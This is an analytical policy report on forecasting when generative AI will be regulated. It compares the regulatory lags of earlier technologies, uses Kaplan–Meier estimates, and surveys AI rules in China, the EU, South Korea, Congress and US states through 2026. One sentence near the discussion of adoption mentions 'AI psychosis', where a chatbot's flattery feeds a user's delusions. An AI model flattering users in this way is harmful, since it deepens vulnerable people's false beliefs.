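A legislature may decide not to pass a law on a new technology because it thinks existing laws already cover it. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that Congress rarely writes a new law for a new technology and does so only when no existing statute fits, as with nuclear weapons in 1946. Kreps thinks existing statutes can fit AI, and calls it "new wine that can fit in older bottles". Courts, for example, are applying the Copyright Act of 1976 to decide whether companies may train AI models on other people's writing.

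Kreps also thinks that members of Congress have little to gain from technology bills, because voters almost never name technology as the country's biggest problem. Users, journalists and investors provide some of the pressure on companies instead. In 2007 Facebook launched a feature called Beacon, which told users' friends what the users had bought on other websites. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition against it, and within weeks Facebook had made it optional. Facebook later shut Beacon down to settle a class-action lawsuit, which suggests that existing law also put pressure on the company.

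"Rarely" is too strong as a claim about history. Courts could already award damages when steamboats, trains or cars injured people, and Congress eventually legislated on all three. The argument works better as a claim about delay. Of the technologies in the table, cars were covered by the most state law and went longest without a federal law, while nuclear energy was covered by no state law and Congress regulated it without delay.

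Radio does not fit the pattern, because a federal licensing law covered broadcasting from the beginning, yet Congress replaced it seven years later. Under the 1912 Act the government had to give a licence to nearly anyone who applied. In 1923 and 1926 federal courts ruled that it could not refuse a licence because of interference or hold a station to its assigned frequency. Almost 200 new stations went on air in the seven months before Congress passed the 1927 Act. So whether an older law still works matters more than whether one exists, and a single court ruling can stop a law from working.

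*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) separates four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change, which gives a more precise way to test comparisons between technologies. The simplest arises when people want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage something new, such as the laws Congress passed on nuclear energy. Another arises when nobody is sure how an existing rule applies. When businesses adopted computers, lawyers wondered whether a print-out could be evidence in court and whether software was tangible property for sales tax.

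The third kind of problem is an old rule that covers too much or too little. The British limits on road locomotives covered too much because they treated a one-ton car like a fourteen-ton traction engine. The last kind is a rule whose original reason has disappeared. The 1912 radio law, for example, was based on the assumption that the airwaves had room for everybody who wanted a licence.

Bennett Moses's categories help explain when laws arrive, though Bennett Moses was not trying to forecast this. Courts can often settle uncertainty case by case, and an amendment may be enough to fix a rule that is too broad or out of date. Only the need for a special law points clearly to a new statute. Many inventions raise none of these problems, and Bennett Moses gives the electric can opener as an example.

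In the January 2026 article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson goes further than Kreps and argues that lawmakers seldom need to respond to new technology. Dickinson argues that the general rules on injury, contract, property and fraud can deal with AI much as they dealt with earlier inventions. In Dickinson's account, new rules arrive because people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. These rules tend to favour the biggest companies, which can afford to shape them and comply with them. Dickinson's examples include the Catholic Church's restrictions on printing, the alarm over novels and magazines, and the comic book scare of the 1950s.

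The pattern would be useful to forecasters if fear reliably led to legislation within a few years, but Dickinson's examples are mixed. After Senate hearings in 1954, for example, comic book publishers adopted their own code to prevent federal intervention, so there would be no date for a first dedicated law. Many of the examples also concern what people could read or watch, and arguments against censorship don't apply easily to physical technologies such as boilers.

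The main reply to both writers is that old laws can fail to cover new harms. When the poisoned sulfanilamide was killing people in 1937, the 1906 Act did not require drugs to be safe. Federal inspectors could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. They would have had no grounds to seize it if the label had said "solution". Families could sue only after someone had died.

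Steamboats are an even more direct test of general law because owners were liable for explosions and, from 1838, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence. Few victims sued, and Langlois and colleagues say one reason is that many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

They also found support for restraint, because explosions per mile fell steadily for decades before any effective federal rule, as boilermakers and engineers improved their methods. The Act of 1838 had no detectable effect, but the Act of 1852 did. Explosions per mile in 1853 were less than a quarter of the rate that the earlier trend predicted, although by 1860 the gap had narrowed to a little under half. Some of the improvement may have come from a new pump that kept boilers full while a boat was docked, which spread in the years just before the 1852 Act. Still, the general law of injury seems to have left a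 good deal of harm that a detailed statute could prevent.

### Is nuclear energy a fair comparison for frontier AI?

Nuclear energy was regulated before its first sale. Including it in the reference class for frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) would therefore change a forecast more than including any other case, but whether it belongs there is disputed.

People often choose the comparison to suit the policy they want. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a statement calling for the openness that people associate with the internet. Those who want a pause in AI research cite the moratorium on genetic engineering. Vermeer chose the four technologies in the RAND study largely because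 influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, so they are not a random sample of past technologies.

Vermeer compares the four on several characteristics, three of which appear below. The last column adds what happened in American law.

| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | High barriers to competing | Physical parts that can be controlled | Federal law |
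|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1946, before the first sale |
| Internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | 1998, for children's data |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Mainly export controls |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Guidelines in the 1970s, then mostly existing laws |

Nuclear technology is the only one with "yes" in all three columns, and the only one that Congress regulated before companies sold it. This is suggestive, but it is only one case. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style rules might suit an AI system that could do widespread harm, takes huge resources to build and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, while internet-style rules might suit a low-risk system. By that reasoning, frontier models and ordinary chatbots could belong to different reference classes.

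*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers who make the comparison point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also note that software is easier to copy and hide than uranium, private companies lead AI development, AI is moving faster, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

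Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of what might fail, such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. This is a fair defence, but none of these uses involves predicting when a technology will be regulated, and a history that is an excellent source of ideas can still be a poor basis for such a prediction.

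AI mostly differs from nuclear energy on all four explanations for why nuclear energy was regulated early. In 1946, people had already seen what an atomic bomb could do. The government owned the technology, no companies were selling it, and there were few existing laws that might have seemed sufficient. By contrast, private companies released frontier AI as a commercial product in countries whose laws on copyright, fraud and injury already applied to it. Scenarios of AI catastrophe are also much less detailed than those of nuclear war, as Vermeer notes, so legislators have less to act on.

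Supporters of the comparison reasonably answer that governments could make AI more like nuclear energy. Some proposals in Hatz's review would control the advanced chips that train frontier models, roughly as governments control fissionable material. However, once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it, which has no close equivalent in the nuclear case. The 1946 nuclear precedent deserves little weight in forecasts now, but forecasters would have good reason to give it more if a government took control of the largest AI projects.

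The civilian reactors of the 1950s are a closer match than the bomb, because private companies ran them under federal licences. But their regulator had already been created in 1946 because of the bomb, so a forecaster who uses their short lag also assumes similar circumstances.

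## What base rates the histories give, and how well one technology predicts another

The histories cover eight technologies. Railways, electricity and the internet each have two entries, one for the United States and one for Britain or the European Union, which makes eleven cases. The table gives the number of years from the first regular public service to each stage.

| Case | Start date | First dedicated law | Standing regulator | Full national regime |
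|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1807 | 31 | 45 | 64 |
| Railways, Britain | 1830 | 10 | 10 | 59 |
| Railways, US | 1830 | 57 | 57 | 76 |
| Electricity, Britain | 1882 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | 38 | 38 | 53 |
| Cars, US | 1896 | 70 | 70 | 70* |
| Aviation, US | 1914 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Radio broadcasting, US | 1920 | 7 | 7 | 7* |
| Nuclear power, US | 1957 | −11 | −11 | −11* |
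| Internet, US | 1989 | 9 | 9 | none after 37 |
| Internet, EU | 1989 | 11 | 27 | 33 |

The asterisks mark an assumption that the law creating the regulator amounted to a full national regime. This is generous for cars, because the 1966 law covered safety but not exhaust fumes.

All the calculations below are original to this report and based on these few hand-coded cases. Someone else reading the same histories could reasonably date several of the cases differently.

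| Stage | Railways, electricity and internet: median (range) | All eleven cases: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated law | 10.5 years (0 to 57) | 11 years (−11 to 70) |
| Standing regulator | 18.5 years (0 to 57) | 12 years (−11 to 70) |
| Full national regime | 53 years (33 to 76) | 53 years (−11 to 76) |

Adding the five extra technologies hardly changes the medians for the first law and the full regime, but the ranges are so wide that a median alone is of little use. The gap between the first law and the full regime is slightly more regular. It was at least fifteen years in the six famous cases, and more than forty years for both railways and electricity in Britain. A first law is therefore weak evidence that a full regime is close.

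### Predicting each technology from the others

If these histories can predict when a new technology will be regulated, they should also predict each other. The test leaves out one technology, takes the median lag of the rest, and compares it with the actual lag. It leaves out both entries for that technology, because a forecaster facing a new technology would have no foreign example of it.

The error is the larger of the predicted and actual lags divided by the smaller. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of ten years for a lag of thirty scores 3. Any lag under one year counts as one year, to avoid dividing by zero.

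| Case | First law: predicted | Actual | Ratio | Full regime: predicted | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 44 | 59 | 1.3 |
| Railways, US | 10 | 57 | 5.7 | 44 | 76 | 1.7 |
| Electricity, Britain | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 59 | 44 | 1.3 |
| Electricity, US | 10.5 | 38 | 3.6 | 59 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Internet, US | 24 | 9 | 2.7 | 56 | over 37 | unresolved |
| Internet, EU | 24 | 11 | 2.2 | 56 | 33 | 1.7 |

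The median error in predicting the first law is a factor of 3.1. With an error of that size, a forecast of ten years could mean anything from about three years to thirty, and half the errors were larger. The only exact prediction, ten years for British railways, was luck, since the same prediction was wrong by 47 years for American railways.

The full regime looks much more predictable, with a median error ratio of 1.3. But because the lags are long, the typical miss was still fifteen years. The result also depends on the choice of dates. If Britain's railway regime dates from 1844, which is defensible, its lag is fourteen years and the error ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.1.

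This test also uses later technologies to predict earlier ones, which no real forecaster could do. The internet rows are the fairest because a forecaster in 1989 could have known all the data behind them. That forecaster would have expected the first internet law in 2013 and a full regime in 2045, but both came much earlier. Congress passed its children's privacy law in 1998, the EU legislated in 2000, and the EU's full regime arrived in 2022.

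The same exercise on all eleven cases gives these median errors:

| Stage | Three famous technologies | All eight technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated law | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Standing regulator | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Full national regime | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Some predictions for the full regime are much worse than the median suggests. The other technologies imply 53 years for both radio, which took seven, and nuclear power, which had its regime before its first sale. Someone who tested only electricity, railways and the internet would be too confident in such predictions.

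One country's experience with a technology does not reliably predict when another will regulate it. Britain took ten years to pass a railway law, which differs from the time Congress took by a factor of 5.7. Britain legislated on electricity immediately, and there the difference was a factor of 38. But the EU's first internet law had almost the same lag as the American one. British and American lags were closer for full regimes, with ratios of 1.3 for railways and 1.2 for electricity.

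### Counting the case that has not finished

The American internet still has no full regulatory regime after 37 years. It is a censored case, meaning that only a minimum time to full regulation is known. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, takes that minimum into account.

The method orders the cases by lag. Each time a regime arrives, the method calculates the fraction of waiting cases that are still waiting afterwards. The running product of these fractions, S(t), estimates the share of technologies that have no full regime t years after their start date.

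Nuclear power already had its regime when sales began, so S, the estimated share of cases still without a regime, starts at 10/11. Radio's regime in year 7 lowers it to 9/11, aviation's in year 24 to 8/11, and the EU's internet regime in year 33 to 7/11, or 64%. The American internet leaves the group in year 37 without a regime, which doesn't change S but reduces the number of remaining cases to six. When British electricity gets its regime in year 44, S therefore falls by a sixth, to 53%. American electricity gets its regime in year 53, when five cases remain, and S falls by a fifth, to 42%.

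The median is year 53, the first year in which S is at or below one half. Dropping the American internet would have given a median of 48.5 years, and treating it as regulated in 2026 would have given 44.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the unfinished case has the same prospects of regulation as other cases that had waited as long. That may be too optimistic for the American internet, given the deadlock in Congress over a privacy law.

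### A forecast for a four-year-old technology

S(t) also gives a forecast for a technology that is already on sale. Let T be its lag, t the years it has waited so far, and s the number of years the forecast looks ahead. The chance that regulation arrives in that period, given that it has not arrived yet, is

P(T ≤ t+s | T > t) = 1 − S(t+s) / S(t)

In these histories, a technology with no full national regime four years after its start date had a 10% chance of getting one in the next ten years. Of the 11 technologies, nuclear power had its regime before year four, and only radio among the other ten got one by year fourteen (S(4) is 10/11 and S(14) is 9/11, so the chance is 1 − 9/10). Generative AI is at about the four-year point, counting from ChatGPT's release.

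The same calculation for other periods, with the first dedicated law added for comparison, gives:

| Years ahead | Full regime, three famous technologies | Full regime, all cases | First dedicated law, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| 20 | 0% | 20% | 56% |
| 30 | 17% | 30% | 67% |
| 40 | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| 50 | 58% | 53% | 78% |

The last column describes a technology that has no dedicated law after four years. The chance that it will be regulated within ten years is either one in ten or a little over one half, depending on which stage counts as regulation.

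The first column shows zeros because there are only six cases and none happened to reach a full regime before year 33, not because the chance is really zero. A constant hazard rate avoids the zeros. The ten cases with any waiting time had 467 years of it in total and produced nine regimes, which gives 1.9% a year, or an 18% chance over ten years. But a constant rate fits these cases badly because most of their full regimes came late.

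### How much eleven cases can tell

One success in ten gives a standard 95% interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true probability. Estimates for longer periods are no more precise. S(44) is 53%, but Greenwood's formula, the usual margin of error for Kaplan–Meier estimates, gives a range of 23% to 83%. The median lag for a first law is 11 years, and eleven independent cases give about 93% confidence that the true median is between 7 and 38 years.

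Even those intervals are too narrow, because the cases are not independent. Britain's lag for electricity was zero partly because ministers wanted to avoid repeating the country's experience with railways. Congress passed its aviation and radio laws within a year of each other, under the same president, so whatever made legislators willing to regulate in 1926 probably helped both.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. For n cases with an average correlation r between them, it is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). Eight of the eleven cases concern the US Congress. If their lags had an average correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as two and a half independent cases. Nobody knows the real correlation, and eleven cases are too few to estimate it.

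The set also leaves out technologies that legislatures ignored, which makes the lags too short and the percentages too high.

Later technologies got their first law sooner, as they should if legislatures learn from earlier ones. The six cases that started before 1900 took a median of 34.5 years to get a first law. The five that started afterwards took a median of nine years, and none took longer than twelve. If the lag were unrelated to the start date, there would be about a 1 in 22 chance that all five later cases took twelve years or less.

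The pattern is suggestive, but I noticed it before calculating the odds, so it is weaker evidence than the figure implies. Using only the later cases raises the four-year-old technology's chance of a full regime within ten years from 10% to 25% (one case in four). Its chance of a first law within ten years becomes four out of four.

### Counting users instead of years

Perhaps later technologies got laws sooner because they spread faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to a set of mostly household technologies and found that the time a technology took to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If legislators respond to the number of people a technology affects, the useful measure is the share of people using it when the law passes. This measure also avoids the argument over start dates, because it doesn't need one.

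Adoption figures exist for only a few of the cases. New York's Pearl Street power station had 59 customers when it opened in 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and hardly anyone in Britain had electricity when Parliament legislated that August. By 1920, when Congress passed the Federal Water Power Act, 34.7% of American households had electricity, according to *The System Builders*, a set of lecture slides.

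Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) report in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 20% of Americans used the internet in 1997 and 60% in 2002. Linear interpolation gives about 28% for 1998, the year Congress passed the children's online privacy law.

| Case | Years to first dedicated law | Share using it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Britain | 0 | almost nobody |
| Electricity, US | 38 | 35% of homes |
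| Internet, US | 9 | about 28% of people |

Within the United States, measuring time by adoption gives much better predictions than counting years. Using electricity to predict the internet gives an error of 1.2 by adoption and 4.2 by years. Even if the 1935 law is treated as the first American electricity law, the error is still smaller by adoption, at about 2.6 against 5.9.

But this is a single pair of laws, and neither had much to do with how many people were using the technology. The 1920 Act was about who could dam rivers and the 1998 Act was about children's data, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Britain's electricity law does not fit at all, since Parliament acted when almost no one used electricity.

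Knittel found that states with a smaller share of homes connected to electricity tended to regulate it sooner, the reverse of what the adoption clock predicts. Adoption and regulation did grow over the same period. Most state electricity commissions date from 1907 to 1922, when the share of households with electricity rose from 8% in 1907 to 16% in 1912 and then past a third. But many other things were growing in those years too, so the shared timing may not mean that adoption drove regulation.

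The adoption clock fails for full regimes. The United States had a full national regime for electricity in 1935, when probably about three-quarters of homes had electricity. Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide, gives 68% of homes in 1929, and the Census Bureau found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes in 1940. Internet use passed three-quarters of Americans around 2012, on a straight line through the figures that Bick and colleagues give, but there is still no full national regime. The adoption clock's prediction is therefore already about fourteen years too early, and the error is growing. The prediction in years, 2045, could still turn out to be right.

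### Is AI spreading quickly?

The adoption clock matters for AI because the two clocks give very different results. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, according to Bick and colleagues. The published version of their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, raises this to 45%. The internet had reached 20% two years after it opened commercially in 1995, and personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

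Other surveys differ, sometimes by a lot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026. Pew Research Center's web version of the same survey (2026) reports that 49% ever use them, up from 33% in 2024. But an Edison Research survey, reported in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), found that 52% used AI every week that February, and 65% by May.

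The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts weekly AI use at 62% for May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of people in the United States who use AI at all at only 28.3%, 24th in the world, even though it estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years of its launch. Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so the two surveys must define AI or choose their respondents differently.

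The best-known case against calling this rapid is AI as Normal Technology, an essay and newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually, as electricity's did, even if the models keep improving quickly. They divide the process into four steps: researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, early users adopt the products, and people and institutions change how they work. Each step has its own limit on speed, and better models remove only the first.

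Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users measures deployment rather than diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but the number who have it is little evidence of how much they use it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. They note that this share rose dramatically after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, because the product began choosing the model for the user. They also think the well-known chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users is misleading, because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with services that began small or by invitation.

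In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Bick and colleagues estimate slightly more, 1% to 5%. Narayanan compares this with the slow reorganisation of factories around electric motors, and expects the transformation brought by AI to take decades as well.

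More recent data on businesses fit this view fairly well. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of American firms were using AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and most of those used it in three functions or fewer. The figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms were much more likely to use AI.

Epoch AI, by contrast, argues that ChatGPT spread faster than its historical trend predicts. Extending that trend to 2022 implies that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of American households and ten and a half to reach 30%. In just under two years, 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly, and about six months later 30% were.

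Epoch AI's trend comes from a small set of consumer goods that all eventually reached 70% of homes, so it leaves out the failures, and it compares households with individuals. Still, the gap between ten years and two and a half is too large for those problems to explain. Epoch AI also concedes part of Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since the share of ChatGPT users who paid fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, and most people were using weaker free models.

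*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. If so, agreement about the speed of adoption would not settle whether electricity belongs in AI's reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

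The two sides mostly measure different things, and both measurements seem sound. AI has reached people faster than any technology in the table, but it has changed their working day much less than you would expect from the number of users.

The number of users is probably a better guide than depth of use to when a first law passes, because some harms need only a user and a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery feeds a user's delusions, among the effects that surprised most observers. Congress passed the children's privacy law when about 28% of Americans were online, long before the internet had reorganised most businesses. Depth of use may matter more for the timing of a full regime, which has to cover an industry's main activities. Nobody seems to have comparable figures on hours of use for electricity or the early internet,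 so predictions based on depth of use can't be tested.

Regulation can also speed up or slow down a technology's diffusion, according to Narayanan's slides. Early airlines, for example, lobbied for federal safety rules to attract passengers. The share of people using a technology when its law passes therefore depends partly on the rules that people expected legislators to write.

### Two clocks, two dates

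The median of 11 years puts a first American law on generative AI in 2033. A threshold of 28% to 35% of people using the technology gives 2024 instead, when Pew found that 33% of adults had used a chatbot. Congress passed no such law that year. The error so far is small, but the threshold rests on one matching pair, so 2024 is not a firm prediction.

The predicted dates for a full regime are much further apart. The median lag of 53 years gives 2075. Predicting from adoption could give a date within a year or two, because three-quarters of Americans could be using AI by then if the surveys showing faster uptake are right. Adoption has already failed to predict a full regime for the internet, so the later date deserves more weight, although the shorter lags of the twentieth century are a reason to expect a regime well before 2075.

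The evidence doesn't show that adoption predicts regulation better than a technology's age does. Adoption did better in the one American comparison that the data allow, and worse for British electricity and for the American internet's full regime. It is hard to tell from earlier technologies which predicts better, because most of them were old by the time they were common. Generative AI became common in two years, so its legal record is a better test than anything in the table.

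## When AI regulation has arrived so far

China, the European Union and South Korea all adopted rules for AI companies within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Four years after the release, the US Congress has not, although several states and the president have acted.

The lags below run from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. This date only roughly matches the first regular service sold to the public, because ChatGPT was free until OpenAI began selling subscriptions in February 2023, and the company had been selling developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. The main alternative is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI research.

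As in the historical cases, the time to regulation runs until a government adopts a law. The duties in an AI law may not apply until years later, so this section also gives the dates when they take effect.

### China

China regulated AI before ChatGPT was released. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules cover apps that choose what people see, such as video feeds and shopping sites. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must register any algorithm that could sway public opinion.

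Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers machine-made or machine-altered images, voices and video, followed on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. Since January 2023, providers have had to label this material and verify their users' identities.

The CAC then published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other regulators on 10 July (Mark, 2023, *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The Measures took effect on 15 August. They bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but exempt research and tools that a company uses only internally. Providers must train their models on lawfully obtained data and keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry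 out a security assessment and register the algorithm. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

The final version was milder than the draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) points to new language that gives "equal importance to development and security". The regulators also dropped the draft's own scale of fines and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content.

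Agencies issued all of these rules without a vote by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, so strictly speaking none of them is a national statute. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but that law was not written for AI, and the article mostly commits the state to supporting and supervising the technology.

It still seems better to count the 2023 Measures as China's first dedicated law, because companies must obey them as they would a statute. That gives a lag of seven months. The definitions require a statute for a first law but only national rules for a full national regime, so a strict coder could reach the odd conclusion that China has a regulator and perhaps a full regime, but no first law.

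### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use and included few rules suited to models with many uses. After ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, lawmakers added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. ChatGPT therefore changed a law that was already being negotiated, much as steamboat disasters sped up bills that Congress had already drafted.

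The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. According to the law firm Cooley, it covers companies that develop, import, distribute or use AI systems, and it applies globally to those that put them on the EU market. Its duties start in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions |
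| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data; makers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent |
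| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |

The last two dates are postponements. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would give more time to organisations that use AI to analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, had described the negotiations as deadlocked before negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

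The later dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* apply only to high-risk systems. The AI Office's power over general-purpose models began on schedule. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the bans on sexual images, which started this month, among the Omnibus's changes.

By date of adoption, the EU reached all three stages in June 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. If the stages are dated by enforcement instead, the standing regulator took 44 months, until the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The full regime won't arrive until December 2027, five years after ChatGPT, assuming the EU doesn't move the date again.

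The earlier coding of the EU's Digital Services Act used the date of adoption, so the consistent date for the AI Act is June 2024. But the Omnibus is a good reason to distrust that date. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it made the first formal amendments to the AI Act and postponed some of the Act's main duties before any company had to comply with them.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 with 260 votes in favour, according to Seoulz, a Korean business site. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or use it in their products or services, including foreign companies (Cooley, 2026).

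The Act covers only three areas. Companies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that decide who gets a loan. They must meet safety obligations for the most capable models. They must also tell people in advance when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and label output that is hard to distinguish from reality.

The EU's duties for the most powerful AI models started five months before South Korea's safety obligations. Korean officials called their obligations a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), which is true only if the comparison is limited to individual countries.

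The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry favours "minimum regulation" and is generally putting off investigations and fines for at least a year. A foreign company may have to appoint a representative in Korea if, for example, it has a million daily users there. The fine for failing to label AI output is small for a large AI company, at most 30 million won (about $20,400) according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

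The lag is 25 months if it ends when the Assembly passed the Act and nearly 38 if it ends when the Act took effect. The ministry counts as a standing regulator even though it is barely using its powers, since the American Interstate Commerce Commission counted as one when it could not enforce its own orders. It is doubtful that the Act amounts to a full national regime until the ministry begins to issue fines.

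### Congress

Congress has passed laws about AI, but none that regulates the companies that make it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, organised federal research and imposed no duties on industry.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best candidate for the first dedicated AI law. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, nearly 30 months after ChatGPT's release. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the FTC enforces this requirement.

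The Act doesn't really fit the definition, though. It covers real photographs as well as fakes, and it binds the people who post images and the sites that host them, not the companies whose systems generate the fakes. The children's privacy law of 1998 was equally narrow and still counted, but it regulated the companies running the websites. The DEFIANCE Act would be just as narrow. It has passed the Senate and would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*.

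Members of Congress have also tried hard to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the lobbying firm ML Strategies (2026) takes as a sign of how contested the idea is even among Republicans. If it had passed, the moratorium would have shielded companies, as Section 230 does, and would have had to be counted separately.

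In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national AI framework that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed enough bills to sort them into several categories, including one for restrictions on developers.

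In September some House Democrats asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but that a law might still take a while.

### The states

The first state rules came early and were modest. In March 2024 Utah passed a law requiring businesses to tell customers, when asked, whether they are dealing with generative AI. Colorado followed in May with a broader law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, but later postponed its start date.

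California was the first state to try to regulate frontier AI. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because it would not have covered smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

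Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Many people now treat SB 53 as the de facto national standard, according to JD Supra.

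New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The state had opened registration for these companies by November, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

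The state lag is 15 months if it ends with Utah's law and 34 months if it ends with SB 53. These laws matter more to a forecast than Rhode Island's 1839 railroad board, which could inspect only the railroads of one small state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California and sell the same models everywhere, so a state law can affect AI well beyond that state.

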